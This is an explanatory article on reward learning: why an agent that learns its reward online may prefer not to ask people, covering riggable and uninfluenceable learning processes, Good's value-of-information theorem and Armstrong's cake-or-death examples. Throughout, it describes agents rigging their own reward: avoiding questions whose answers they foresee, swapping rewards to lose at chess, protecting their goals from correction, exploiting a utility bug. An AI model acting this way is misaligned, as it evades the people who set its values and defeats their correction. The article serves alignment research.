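# Why an agent that learns its reward may choose not to ask

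## How an agent learns its reward by asking

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, an artificial agent learns from people what it should aim for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers specify the aim themselves by writing a reward function, a rule that scores every possible course of events, and the agent tries to get the highest score. A reward learner starts with several candidate reward functions, unsure which is right, and gathers evidence while it acts, for instance by asking a person questions. Whether it has any reason to ask depends on how its designers connect the answers to the score. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out the mathematics of that connection in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, building on earlier work by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter on agents that tamper with their feedback.

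Designers turn to people because writing a good reward function by hand is hard. They usually start with a simple proxy, see the agent find an easy behaviour that scores well but is nothing like what they meant, then patch the proxy and try again. Some tasks lack even a decent proxy. A robot learning to grasp objects has no reliable measure of success, so *Active Reward Learning* has the robot ask a human expert to judge a selection of its attempts. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) still calls reward design "a fundamental challenge", and its method learns from people's ratings of what a robot did. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to recover a reward function from an expert's behaviour, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) explains.

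Much of this work separates learning from acting. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes the common method as having two phases, first learning a model of the reward and then training an agent to maximise it. The agent cannot influence what is learned about the reward, because that learning ends before the agent starts. It also cannot stop halfway through a task to ask what the person meant. A page on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, gives this as one reason to combine the phases. People would like AI systems to ask them when in doubt, and an agent can benefit from asking only if it keeps learning while it acts.

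When an agent learns its reward and maximises it at the same time, the person's answer becomes a future event that affects the agent's score and whose causes the agent may control, so the agent can plan around it. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and earns reward, indirectly, when the user enters it correctly. That algorithm does better by giving the user the password. Recommender systems are in nearly the same situation. Their reward is usually a click, which depends on what the user is like at the time, and Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system can gain by changing the user into someone who clicks more. *Reward function learning the value function* compares the shift to the difference between looking up the right aim on a read-only list and looking it up on a list that the agent can also write on.

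### Histories, rewards and learning processes

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the agent acts for $n$ turns. On each turn it takes an action $a$ and then receives an observation $o$. The history $h_m$ is the record, in order, of the actions and observations from the first $m$ turns, and $h_n$ is a complete history.

The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each history. The environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation, given the history so far and the latest action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior $\xi$, a probability distribution over possible environments, and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

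A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every complete history. (Scoring whole histories loses nothing, since rewards handed out turn by turn add up to one number at the end.) What remains is the link between what happened and which $R$ is right. That is the learning process $\rho$, which gives, for every complete history, a probability for each reward function:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

This definition doesn't guarantee that the agent learns anything. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, his informal introduction to the paper, Armstrong imagines an AI that is supposed to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. The AI writes on the ground whichever is easier to produce and then takes what it wrote as the truth, which still counts as a learning process under the formal definition.

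The agent picks the policy with the highest expected score, where the expected score of $\pi$ from the start is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

For each possible history $h_n$, the formula takes the score under every candidate reward function $R$, weights it by the probability that $\rho$ gives that candidate at the end, and adds the results. It then averages these sums over the histories to which the policy might lead. In the inner sum, $h_n$ determines both the score under each $R$ and the weight on that score. An action such as asking a question can therefore change how the outcome is scored as well as the outcome itself. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows $\rho$ and all the relevant probabilities, so it takes both effects into account when it plans.

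### The child and the parent

The running example is a child who may become a banker or a doctor, and there are two candidate reward functions. Under $R_B$, becoming a banker earns 10 points and becoming a doctor earns nothing. Under $R_D$, becoming a doctor earns 1 point and becoming a banker earns nothing. The difference between 10 and 1 reflects the assumption that the banker's reward is much easier to obtain.

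In the original, the child asks either its mother or its father. We need only one parent here because we are only comparing asking with not asking. On the first turn the child asks or stays silent, and on the second it takes up a career. The child loses no points by asking, and both careers stay open. (In the paper's simulation, the agent walks to a parent on a small grid and loses a tenth of a point per step.) The parent always gives a definite answer. Let $p$ be the child's probability that the answer would be "banker".

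If the child asks, the learning process is simple. After "banker", $R_B$ is right with probability 1, and after "doctor", $R_D$ is.

If the child stays silent, the history contains no answer, yet $\rho$ must still supply probabilities, because it supplies them for every complete history. Call the probability that it gives to $R_B$ in that case $d$. The child's score then comes from the mixture

$$d\,R_B + (1-d)\,R_D,$$

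under which banking is worth $10d$ points and medicine $1-d$. This mixture is the default reward: the reward function, or blend of them, that sets the agent's score if it never asks. In their simulation Armstrong and colleagues choose $d = 1/2$, which they call "the most obvious default". A silent child would get 5 points for becoming a banker and half a point for becoming a doctor.

The number $p$ is a belief about what a parent would say, and it changes with the evidence. The designers set $d$, and the definition of a learning process does not require it to match $p$. The two are easy to confuse, especially when both are one half.

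### Riggable and unriggable

A learning process is riggable if the agent can shift its expected result by its own choices, and unriggable if the expected result is the same whatever the agent does. To make "expected result" exact, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions themselves. After a complete history the average is

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R,$$

which is again a reward function. The process is unriggable for the prior $\xi$ if, from every history $h_m$ onwards, the quantity

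$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

does not depend on the policy $\pi$.

The child can either ask or stay silent. Asking gives an expected reward function of $p\,R_B + (1-p)\,R_D$, and staying silent gives $d\,R_B + (1-d)\,R_D$. These are equal exactly when $p = d$. With an even default ($d = 1/2$), the process is therefore unriggable if the child thinks both answers are equally likely, and riggable otherwise.

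If a child already knows that the parent will say "doctor", then $p = 0$ while $d$ is still one half. Asking leads to $R_D$ for certain, and silence leads to an equal mix of $R_D$ and $R_B$. The child can therefore influence its own reward function just by not asking, without lying to the parent or pressuring them.

Asking can reduce an agent's uncertainty about its reward function even when the learning process is unriggable. Armstrong illustrates this with a tossed coin that decides between two reward functions and that the agent may look at or leave alone. If the agent looks, it will become certain of one reward function or the other, with even odds. If it does not look, it stays at fifty-fifty. Looking reduces the variance from 1/4 to 0, but the average belief is the same either way. This is the principle of conservation of expected evidence, by which someone who updates properly cannot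 expect their beliefs to move in a direction chosen in advance.

### Uninfluenceable

The stronger property concerns where the right reward function comes from. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, with no mention of what the agent does, such that for every complete history

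$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The agent then learns about the reward only by learning which environment it is in, and $\eta$ converts its beliefs about the environment into beliefs about the reward.

The child's process fits this pattern if the parent's opinion determines the correct reward, whether or not anyone ever hears it. Then $\eta$ selects $R_B$ in a world where the parent would say "banker" and $R_D$ in a world where the parent would say "doctor". Asking reveals which world the child lives in. If the child stays silent, it keeps its prior belief $p$, so the formula requires $d = p$. The default therefore has to match what the child currently expects to hear and can no longer be set freely.

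Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. When the formula for an uninfluenceable process is substituted into the test for unriggability, the policy enters only through the average of $P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$ over the histories that the agent might see. For a Bayesian, that average equals today's belief, $P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)$, which doesn't depend on the policy. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, relied on the same fact in the exchange that prompted *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. Shah was defending assistance games, models in which a person and an agent share a true reward function that only the person knows. Since that function is fixed by construction, an optimal agent cannot rig what it learns about it. Armstrong agreed, but warned that many processes only appear to work this way. For example, an AI that starts at fifty-fifty and updates on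 "what the programmer says" seems to be a model Bayesian, but its process is riggable because the AI can affect what the programmer says.

The converse does not hold. Suppose that when the child stays silent, a fair coin marked "banker" on one side and "doctor" on the other decides in the parent's place, and the child sees how it lands. The parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the coin. Asking and staying silent then give the same expected reward function, $(R_B + R_D)/2$, so the process is unriggable. Now take a world where the parent would say "banker" and the coin would show "doctor". A child who asks and hears "banker" is certain of $R_B$ while this world is still possible, so $\eta$ must select $R_B$ in it. A child who stays silent and sees "doctor" is certain of $R_D$ while this world is still possible, so $\eta$ must also select $R_D$ in it. No $\eta$ can do both.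 In that world the child does determine its own reward function by asking or staying silent, though it cannot tell that it is in that world. Armstrong and colleagues give this argument with the father in place of the coin.

Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested a comparison with medical trials. An unriggable process is like a treatment with no average effect, which may still help some patients and harm others, while an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient.

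The difference can have serious consequences. In another example from the 2020 paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it swaps, the probability that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

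Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of environments is rich enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history, and therefore the same best policies. The set of all deterministic environments is always rich enough. The uninfluenceable process can involve reward functions that nobody proposed. In the example of the child with the coin, it assigns the reward function $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$, which penalises becoming a doctor, to the world where parent and coin both point to banking. Armstrong adds in *Learning and manipulating learning* that the enlarged set may have to include "impossible" environments. The equivalence is therefore algebraic, and does not show that some real fact about the world was fixing the reward all along.

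An unriggable process can also become riggable when the agent learns something new. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong describes an agent that finds one parent's diary before it asks anyone. Similarly, if a sibling tells the child with the coin that the parent favours medicine, $p$ falls but the coin stays fair, so the process becomes riggable. An uninfluenceable process stays unriggable, because the news shifts the child's expectations equally whether or not the child plans to ask.

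Both properties concern how an agent learns its reward function, and neither ensures that the function is a good one. Koen Holtman, in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, described an agent whose reward function is fixed from the start and measures how much its human teacher smiles. Its learning process is unriggable because nothing the agent does can change the reward function, but the agent still has an incentive to drug the teacher.

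The default reward is the key quantity in the choice between asking and staying silent. Each clue about the parent's opinion changes $p$ but does not change a default that the designers fixed in advance. The value of information is the best expected score with an answer minus the best expected score without one, and the first score depends on $p$ while the second depends on $d$.

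## Why a free question cannot hurt when the reward is fixed

If a child's default always matches its belief ($d = p$), its reward is fixed, meaning that the right reward function is the same whether or not it asks. Asking a free question, one that carries no penalty and leaves every later action available, then never lowers the child's expected score. This follows from a general theorem about agents that maximise expected utility, which for a reward learner is expected score.

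The statistician I. J. Good proved the theorem in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He was answering a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer about the view that probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to everything known about the race. Both probabilities are correct, so Ayer asked why a gambler should bet according to the second. Good answered that people who use more evidence expect, by their own estimates, to do better, as long as the evidence is free. This includes evidence they already have on file, since looking it up is itself an observation.

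Others had reached the result earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, found it in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. In Hosiasson's example, a card lying face down has a 3 in 13 chance of being a jack, queen or king. Someone then notices a mark on its back and recalls that only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, so the chance drops to 1 in 5. Hosiasson showed that a gambler's total expected gains over a series of bets are at least as large with more information as with less. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the result in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that he never published, and Leonard Savage proved one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, sees the real contribution of this tradition as its definition of the value of a state of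 belief, rather than the theorem. Under this definition, a state of belief is worth whatever the agent gets from the action that the belief leads it to choose.

### The proof

Let $\mu$ stand for an environment, as before. When the reward is fixed, the environment determines which reward function is right (or how likely each one is to be right), so each later course of action $a$ has a single expected score in it, $u(a,\mu)$. Let $k$ stand for an answer, and suppose that exactly one answer comes back. An agent that stays silent has to choose one action for all environments, and the best it can expect is

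$$V_{\text{silent}} = \max_a \sum_\mu P(\mu)\,u(a,\mu).$$

An agent that asks can choose a different action after each answer. Before asking, it expects

$$V_{\text{ask}} = \sum_k P(k)\,\max_a \sum_\mu P(\mu \mid k)\,u(a,\mu).$$

The proof that $V_{\text{ask}} \ge V_{\text{silent}}$ takes three steps.

1. By Bayes' rule, $P(k)\,P(\mu \mid k) = P(\mu)\,P(k \mid \mu)$. Moving $P(k)$ inside the maximum doesn't change which action is best, because $P(k)$ is never negative. This gives
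$$V_{\text{ask}} = \sum_k \max_a g(a,k), \qquad g(a,k) = \sum_\mu P(\mu)\,P(k \mid \mu)\,u(a,\mu).$$
Here $g(a,k)$ is the part of action $a$'s expected score that comes from the cases in which the answer would be $k$.

2. Exactly one answer comes back, so these parts add up to the whole expected score of $a$. Therefore
$$V_{\text{silent}} = \max_a \sum_k g(a,k).$$

3. Let $a^*$ be the action that the silent agent would choose. For every answer $k$, the largest $g(a,k)$ is at least $g(a^*,k)$. Adding these inequalities over all the answers gives $V_{\text{ask}} \ge V_{\text{silent}}$.

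The average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages, because an agent that has asked can still ignore the answer and do $a^*$, so it has every option the silent agent had and more. The two sides are equal only if $a^*$ is still a best choice after every answer the agent thinks possible. Otherwise, the question has positive value.

### The child with a fixed reward

Suppose the child thinks both answers are equally likely. The table below gives $g(a,k)$ for each career and each answer. For example, banking gets 5 in the first row because it has a one-half chance of being right and worth 10 points.

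| | Become a banker | Become a doctor | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent would say "banker" | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Parent would say "doctor" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

A child that doesn't ask must pick one career for both rows, and its best choice, banking, earns 5 points. A child that asks can pick the better career in each row, for a total of 5.5. The extra half point comes entirely from the second row, where the child would otherwise have become a banker and earned nothing.

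Armstrong and colleagues include this case in their simulation, with two parents who always agree. Asking isn't quite free, because each step carries a small penalty, but the trained agent asks anyway. It visits the father, who is nearer, and then goes to the career he named. This takes three steps and has an expected score of 5.2, compared with 4.9 for going straight for the money, which takes one step.

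With other odds, the silent child expects the larger of $10p$ and $1-p$, and the child that asks expects $10p + (1-p)$. The value of information is the difference, which is $1-p$ when $p$ is at least 1/11 and $10p$ when it is smaller. It peaks at $p = 1/11$, where the child is indifferent between the two careers and the answer is worth 10/11 of a point. The answer is worth much more here than at even odds, even though the child is less uncertain about what the parent would say, because its value depends on how much it would improve the child's choice rather than how much it would reduce the child's uncertainty.

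Now suppose the child foresees the answer "doctor", so that $p = 0$. A silent child expects 0 points from banking and 1 point from medicine, so it becomes a doctor and gets 1 point. A child that asks hears "doctor", makes the same choice and also gets 1 point, so asking makes no difference to its score. A child that skips the question still acts on the answer it would have heard, so it isn't avoiding that answer. This depends on the default having moved to $d = 0$ along with the child's belief.

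### The convex curve

Ramsey's version of the argument uses a graph of the child's expected score against its belief $p$ that "banker" is right. Banking gives a straight line that rises from 0 to 10, and medicine gives one that falls from 1 to 0. If the child always picks the career with the higher expected score, its score is the higher of the two lines, which falls slightly from 1 to 10/11 and then climbs to 10. This curve is convex, which means that a straight line joining any two points on it never passes below it. The curve would still be convex with more careers, because each one adds another straight line and the maximum of straight lines is always convex.

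An answer moves the child's belief along the horizontal axis. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of the child's possible new beliefs equals the current belief. Starting from even odds, the parent's answer moves the belief to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best scores at those two points are 1 and 10, which average 5.5. The curve is at 5 when $p$ is one half, so the value of information is half a point. Jensen's inequality says that for a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average. Because the curve is convex, a free answer cannot lower the expected best score.

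Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Ramsey also considered evidence that shifts a probability without settling the question. The possible beliefs after such evidence are closer together, so the line joining their points on the curve is shorter and the gap is usually smaller. Ramsey assumed an agent that can adjust its action continuously. Its curve bends everywhere, so any relevant evidence has some value. The child has only two careers to choose from, and its curve is straight on either side of 1/11, so evidence that keeps the belief on one side has no value to it.

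For example, suppose the child starts with even odds between "banker" and "doctor" and mishears the parent one time in four. Hearing "doctor" lowers its probability for "banker" to 1/4. Banking then has an expected score of 2.5 and medicine 0.75, so the child becomes a banker whatever it hears. An answer can change its decision only if it mishears less than one time in eleven. If it mishears one time in twenty, asking raises its expected score from 5 to 5.225.

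That child will sometimes be worse off for having asked. One time in forty, the parent says "banker", the child hears "doctor", and it gets nothing instead of 10 points. These cases lower its average score by 0.25, while the cases in which it correctly hears "doctor" raise it by 0.475. The theorem is about expected scores, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. It does not guarantee that every answer will help, or that an observer with better probabilities would think asking was wise.

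The standard reference in economics is David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which extends the result to a choice between two sources of information. One source is at least as useful as another to every agent, in every decision, exactly when adding random noise to the first would reproduce the second. Hearing a parent clearly is therefore at least as good for the child as mishearing them, whatever the careers are worth. Good's theorem is the extreme case in which the second source is pure noise, which is no better than silence.

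Skyrms uses the convex curve to show that the form of the evidence matters little. The argument requires the agent's present belief to equal the average of the beliefs it expects to end up with. The agent doesn't need to be able to put what it learned into words, so a change in the parent's tone of voice would be enough evidence.

### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms spells out several premises that Good's proof takes for granted, and economists have found others by studying cases where free information does harm. For a reward learner the full list is:

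- The agent maximises expected score, using a single probability distribution.
- The question is free.
- Every action that was open before the question is still open after it.
- The agent updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best action, and it expects to do both.
- Nobody else reacts to what the agent knows.
- The score of an action in a given world does not depend on whether the agent asked.

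The most common exception is a question that isn't free. In the simulation of Armstrong and colleagues, an agent at even odds would stop asking if visiting the nearest parent added more than five steps to its route. Asking can also have drawbacks that are harder to see. *Information Avoidance*, by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, reviews cases of people who decline useful information that costs no money, such as investors who avoid looking at their portfolios when the stock market is down. If looking is painful, a full calculation has to count the pain against looking.

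Asking can also make it impossible to take the action that the answer was meant to inform. Skyrms takes an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He lights it beforehand to check, which shows that it was dry but leaves it useless when the moment comes.

Skyrms uses an example to show why the agent must expect to update properly. A prisoner believes that a captor is about to put a worm in the prisoner's brain, and that the worm will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner does better by skipping the experiment, even if it is free.

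Agents who reason perfectly well may still distrust their future choices. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies a consumer whose preferences change over time and who can find out for free how much a product will harm their later welfare. Suppose that smoking tomorrow would give a smoker 6 points of pleasure and then cause either 8 or 20 points of harm, with equal probability. Today the smoker wants to abstain in either case, but tomorrow they will give the harm only half as much weight. If they don't know the harm, they will compare 6 points of pleasure with 7, half the average harm of 14, and abstain. If they have learned that the harm is 8, they will compare 6 with 4 and smoke, which is a loss of 2 points by today's standards. Since this happens half the time, finding out leaves the smoker 1 point worse off on average, by those same standards.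 In some equilibria of the paper's model, the consumer stops learning early for this kind of reason, and in all of those equilibria the consumer is better off at every stage than with complete learning.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows how free information can hurt when other people react to it. Hirshleifer's traders own claims to corn, and each claim pays out in only one of two possible future states of the world. A trader who secretly learns which state is coming can sell the worthless claims and buy valuable ones at the old prices. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, this raises the trader's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, consistent with Good's theorem. If the state is announced publicly before trading starts, however, prices change at once and nobody can insure against it. A farmer whose crop needs rain and a farmer whose crop needs sun can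 protect each other only while neither knows the weather. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse traders would pay an outsider to keep quiet. If they also had investments to redirect, they would have to weigh the benefit of knowing against the lost insurance.

The remaining general exceptions concern how the agent weighs its prospects. Under the independence condition of expected utility theory, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that any violation of this condition leads to some choice in which the agent avoids information. Suppose someone prefers a certain million dollars to a 10 in 11 chance of five million, but also prefers a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. They enter a draw with an 11 percent chance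 of success. If it succeeds, they get their choice of the first two prospects, and otherwise they get nothing. If they choose before the draw, they pick the gamble, which gives them a 10 percent chance of five million overall. If they wait until the draw has succeeded, they take the certain million, so waiting gives them an 11 percent chance of one million overall, which they like less. They would therefore rather choose without seeing the draw. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, noted that Wakker's argument concerns a setting where a two-stage lottery is equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities, which may not fit people who care about the stages themselves.

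*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2008) discusses agents with imprecise probabilities, meaning agents that give an event a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose such an agent judges each option by its lowest expected score. It is offered a bet on a fair coin that wins 10 points on heads and loses 5 on tails. The expected score is 2.5 points, so the agent accepts. Someone has also tossed a second coin, whose bias is completely unknown, and offers to tell the agent whether the two coins landed the same way up. If the answer is "the same", the probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes the probability that the second coin did, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The answer "different" also leaves a range from 0 to 1. After either answer, the bet's lowest expected score is a loss of 5 points, so the agent declines the bet and gets nothing.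 By its own count, hearing the answer leaves it 2.5 points worse off.

Another exception is evidential decision theory, which rates an action by the outcomes it is evidence for, even if it does not cause them. Skyrms illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take either a closed box alone or the closed box and a visible \$1,000. The closed box contains \$1,000,000 if a psychological test predicted that the person would take it alone, and is empty otherwise. If the test is right 60 percent of the time, an evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box and expects \$600,000. If the experimenter offers a free look inside before the choice, someone who looks will take both boxes whatever they see, since that adds \$1,000 either way. But taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, so an evidential decision theorist expects only \$401,000 after planning to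 look, and turns down the offer.

A riggable reward learner can prefer silence even when none of these exceptions applies, and it is a perfect Bayesian with full control over its later choices and a free, private question to ask. It breaks the last premise on the list. The proof used the same scores $u(a,\mu)$ for the silent agent and the agent that asks, which an uninfluenceable learning process guarantees through its rule $\eta$. A riggable process can score the same career differently in the same world, depending on whether the child asked. If the parent would say "doctor", a child that asks and still becomes a banker gets no reward, while a child that becomes a banker without asking is rewarded according to the default. Asking and then ignoring the answer is no longer as good as not asking, so the third step of the proof fails.

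## Three errors that make a value learner prefer not to ask

Eight years before the 2020 paper, Armstrong's forum post *Cake, or death!* (2012) described agents that prefer not to ask. In its example, an agent does not know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, a choice taken from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. One candidate reward function, $R_{\text{cake}}$, gives 1 point for each cake and nothing for deaths. The other, $R_{\text{death}}$, gives 1 point for each death and nothing for cakes. The agent thinks each is equally likely to be right. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmer, without penalty, which function is right. Once the programmer answers, the agent is certain.

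A later workshop paper, Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), describes three versions of the problem. Both texts use the terms "values" and "utility functions", but their value learner is a reward learner. If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because a one-half chance of 3 points beats a one-half chance of 1 point. Its expected score is then 1.5. Asking scores only 1 in all three versions, for a different reason each time.

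### Judging future choices by present values

In the first version, the agent has no idea what the programmer will say. Three histories are possible: the agent asks, hears "cake" and bakes one cake; it asks, hears "death" and causes three deaths; or it stays silent and causes three deaths.

The formula for the expected score, written for an action $a$ and the histories $h$ that may follow it, is

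$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R(h).$$

The first agent replaces $P(R \mid h)$ with $P(R \mid a)$, the probability of $R$ given only what it knows now and the action it is considering. That probability is one half for both reward functions, whether or not the agent plans to ask. So it counts a cake as half a point and three deaths as 1.5 points, even in histories where the programmer has settled the matter. Asking then scores

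$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 3\right)=1.$$

The loss comes entirely from the answer "cake", since after "death" the agent does what it would have done anyway. If the programmer says "cake", the agent will bake, which by its present standards earns half a point instead of 1.5. This happens half the time, so asking seems to lower its score by half a point on average.

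Good's theorem assumes that the agent can hear an answer and ignore it, but this agent can't, because its later self will act on the answer. It is like a smoker who would rather not find out how harmful smoking is.

With the correct weights, a cake is worth a full point after the answer "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 points after the answer "death". Asking scores

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 3=2,$$

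silence still scores 1.5, and the agent asks. Dewey, in *Value loading* (2012), gives the correct formula and notes that it avoids this version of the problem but not the more advanced one. Armstrong warns that the mistake is easy to make without noticing. He found it again in 2016, in an example by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about an agent that is unsure whether to make a delivery to someone's home or office.

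The first error is closely related to Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals. A future version with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones, so the system has a reason to prevent the change. The cake-or-death agent has the same reason to avoid asking the programmer, because the answer would change its goals.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument. It concludes that an agent's ability to rewrite its own utility function is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of rewriting and judges the future by its current utility function. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. If it judged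 the future by the utility function it would have by then, it would use the bug and stop caring about chess.

Everitt and colleagues' recommendation that an agent judge the future by its current utility function is compatible with Armstrong's criticism if "current utility function" means the whole rule for scoring histories. In the correct formula, the inner sum $\sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R(h)$ gives each complete history one number that never changes. As a commenter on *Value loading* pointed out, this sum is really a single utility function written in a complicated way. It already specifies how each answer should count, so an agent that uses it does judge the future by its current utility function. The first agent goes wrong by using today's even mixture of the two reward functions in place of the whole rule.

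This also means that the correction does not fix a faulty rule. If $P(R \mid h)$ gives the agent an easier reward function in histories where it stays silent, the corrected agent still has an incentive to stay silent.

### A foreseen answer that counts only if the agent hears it

The second version keeps the correct formula, but the agent has already worked out from earlier evidence that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will become certain of $R_{\text{cake}}$, bake one cake and get 1 point. If it stays silent, the history contains no answer, so the learning rule still assigns probability one half to each reward function, and killing three people has an expected score of 1.5. The agent therefore kills three people without asking, even though it knows the programmer would have told it to bake a cake.

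Learning about the programmer changed the agent's predictions but not its values. Armstrong compares its ignorance to plausible deniability, where someone avoids hearing a thing so they can later say they didn't know. A commenter on his later post *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* describes a manager who pays employees by their sales and would forbid any unscrupulous method they asked about, but doesn't ask how they make the sales. The manager and the employees both gain from not asking. People in this position usually want a defense against an accuser, but the agent avoids the answer only because its own score depends on whether it has heard it.

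The same rule can make an agent far too eager to ask. Suppose it could make three cakes but cause only one death. Hearing "cake" would be worth 3 points, and silence would still be worth 1.5, so the agent would give up almost 1.5 points to be told something it already knows. Armstrong adds that the sacrifice could include very painful effects on people.

Armstrong and colleagues produced both behaviours in their simulation of the child who may become a banker or a doctor. In one run, both parents were certain to say "doctor". The trained agent walked straight to the money without asking anyone and scored 4.9 points by its own count. By either parent's reward function, it scored −0.1, the penalty for one step. An agent that accepted the answer it foresaw would have fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. In another run, the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent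 walked to the mother, heard the answer it expected and came back for the money, scoring 9.5 points. Under either reward function, it would have scored higher by walking straight to the money, which is worth 9.9 points if "banker" is the right answer.

Procedures that sound more careful can contain the same error. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that wants to learn from two guards, one truthful and one a liar, whether people prefer cake or death. Its rule is to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is sure, to ask that guard and take the answer as true. Suppose it is nearly sure the red guard is truthful and expects that guard to say "cake". If deaths are easier to produce, its best plan is to leave before it becomes sure, because the rule gives no weight to an answer that the AI only expects.

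Armstrong's remedy starts from the conservation of expected evidence, which keeps a Bayesian's average future belief equal to its present one. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle is closely related: an agent that knows what its future probabilities will be should already have them. Armstrong wants the same to hold for values. For every reward function $R$ and every action $a$, including the decision not to ask,

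$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(R \mid a)\right]=P(R).$$

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The condition still allows the agent to learn from an answer that could go either way, as it did when it looked at the tossed coin. But when the agent foresees the answer "cake", asking is certain to move the probability of $R_{\text{cake}}$ from one half to 1, which breaks the condition.

The agent satisfies the condition only if it becomes certain of $R_{\text{cake}}$ as soon as it foresees the answer. Even if it stays silent, it then values three deaths at nothing and one cake at 1 point, so it bakes the cake whether or not it asks and has no reason to avoid the question. For the child, the same condition required the default $d$ to equal the belief $p$. An agent gains by avoiding the question only when the default offers more than the foreseen answer.

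### When the right value is the hard one

The condition covers only statements about values, but in the third version the agent avoids a statement that combines values with facts. The agent can now make either three of one thing or one of the other. Each is equally likely to be the easy one, which it can make three of, and it will find out which before it has to act. If it hears nothing else, it will make three of the easy one, which scores 1.5 under its even mixture.

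Suppose a reliable source is ready to tell the agent that the right value is the hard one. If the agent hears this, then once it finds out which option is hard, it will value that option and make a single unit of it for 1 point, so it would rather not hear. If the source were going to say that the right value is the easy one, hearing it would be worth 3 points, and the agent would strongly prefer to hear it.

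Conservation of expected ethics does not help, because the set-up is symmetrical between cake and death. The statement leaves the probability of each reward function at one half. It changes how that probability depends on the facts, as the probabilities of $R_{\text{cake}}$ show:

| | If cake is easy | If cake is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hears the statement | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The agent avoids the statement | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

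The condition compares only the averages. Armstrong therefore strengthens it, so that it has to hold given any fact $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(R \mid f, a)\right]=P(R \mid f).$$

The two rows of the table must now agree in every column. An agent that foresees the statement has to give $R_{\text{cake}}$ probability 0 if cake is easy, even if it never hears it. Three units of the easy thing are then worth nothing to the agent, and it makes one unit of the hard thing for 1 point either way.

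The chess game in which an agent may swap its reward before the coin toss has the same structure. Given that the agent will play white, the probability that it is rewarded for a white win is 1 without the swap and 0 with it, so the conditional condition forbids the swap. The plain condition permits it, because the probability averaged over both sides is one half either way. The third error can also turn into the second, much as the diary in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* makes an unriggable process riggable. For example, an agent that finds out early that cake is easy can predict that the statement would lower the probability of $R_{\text{cake}}$ from one half to 0.

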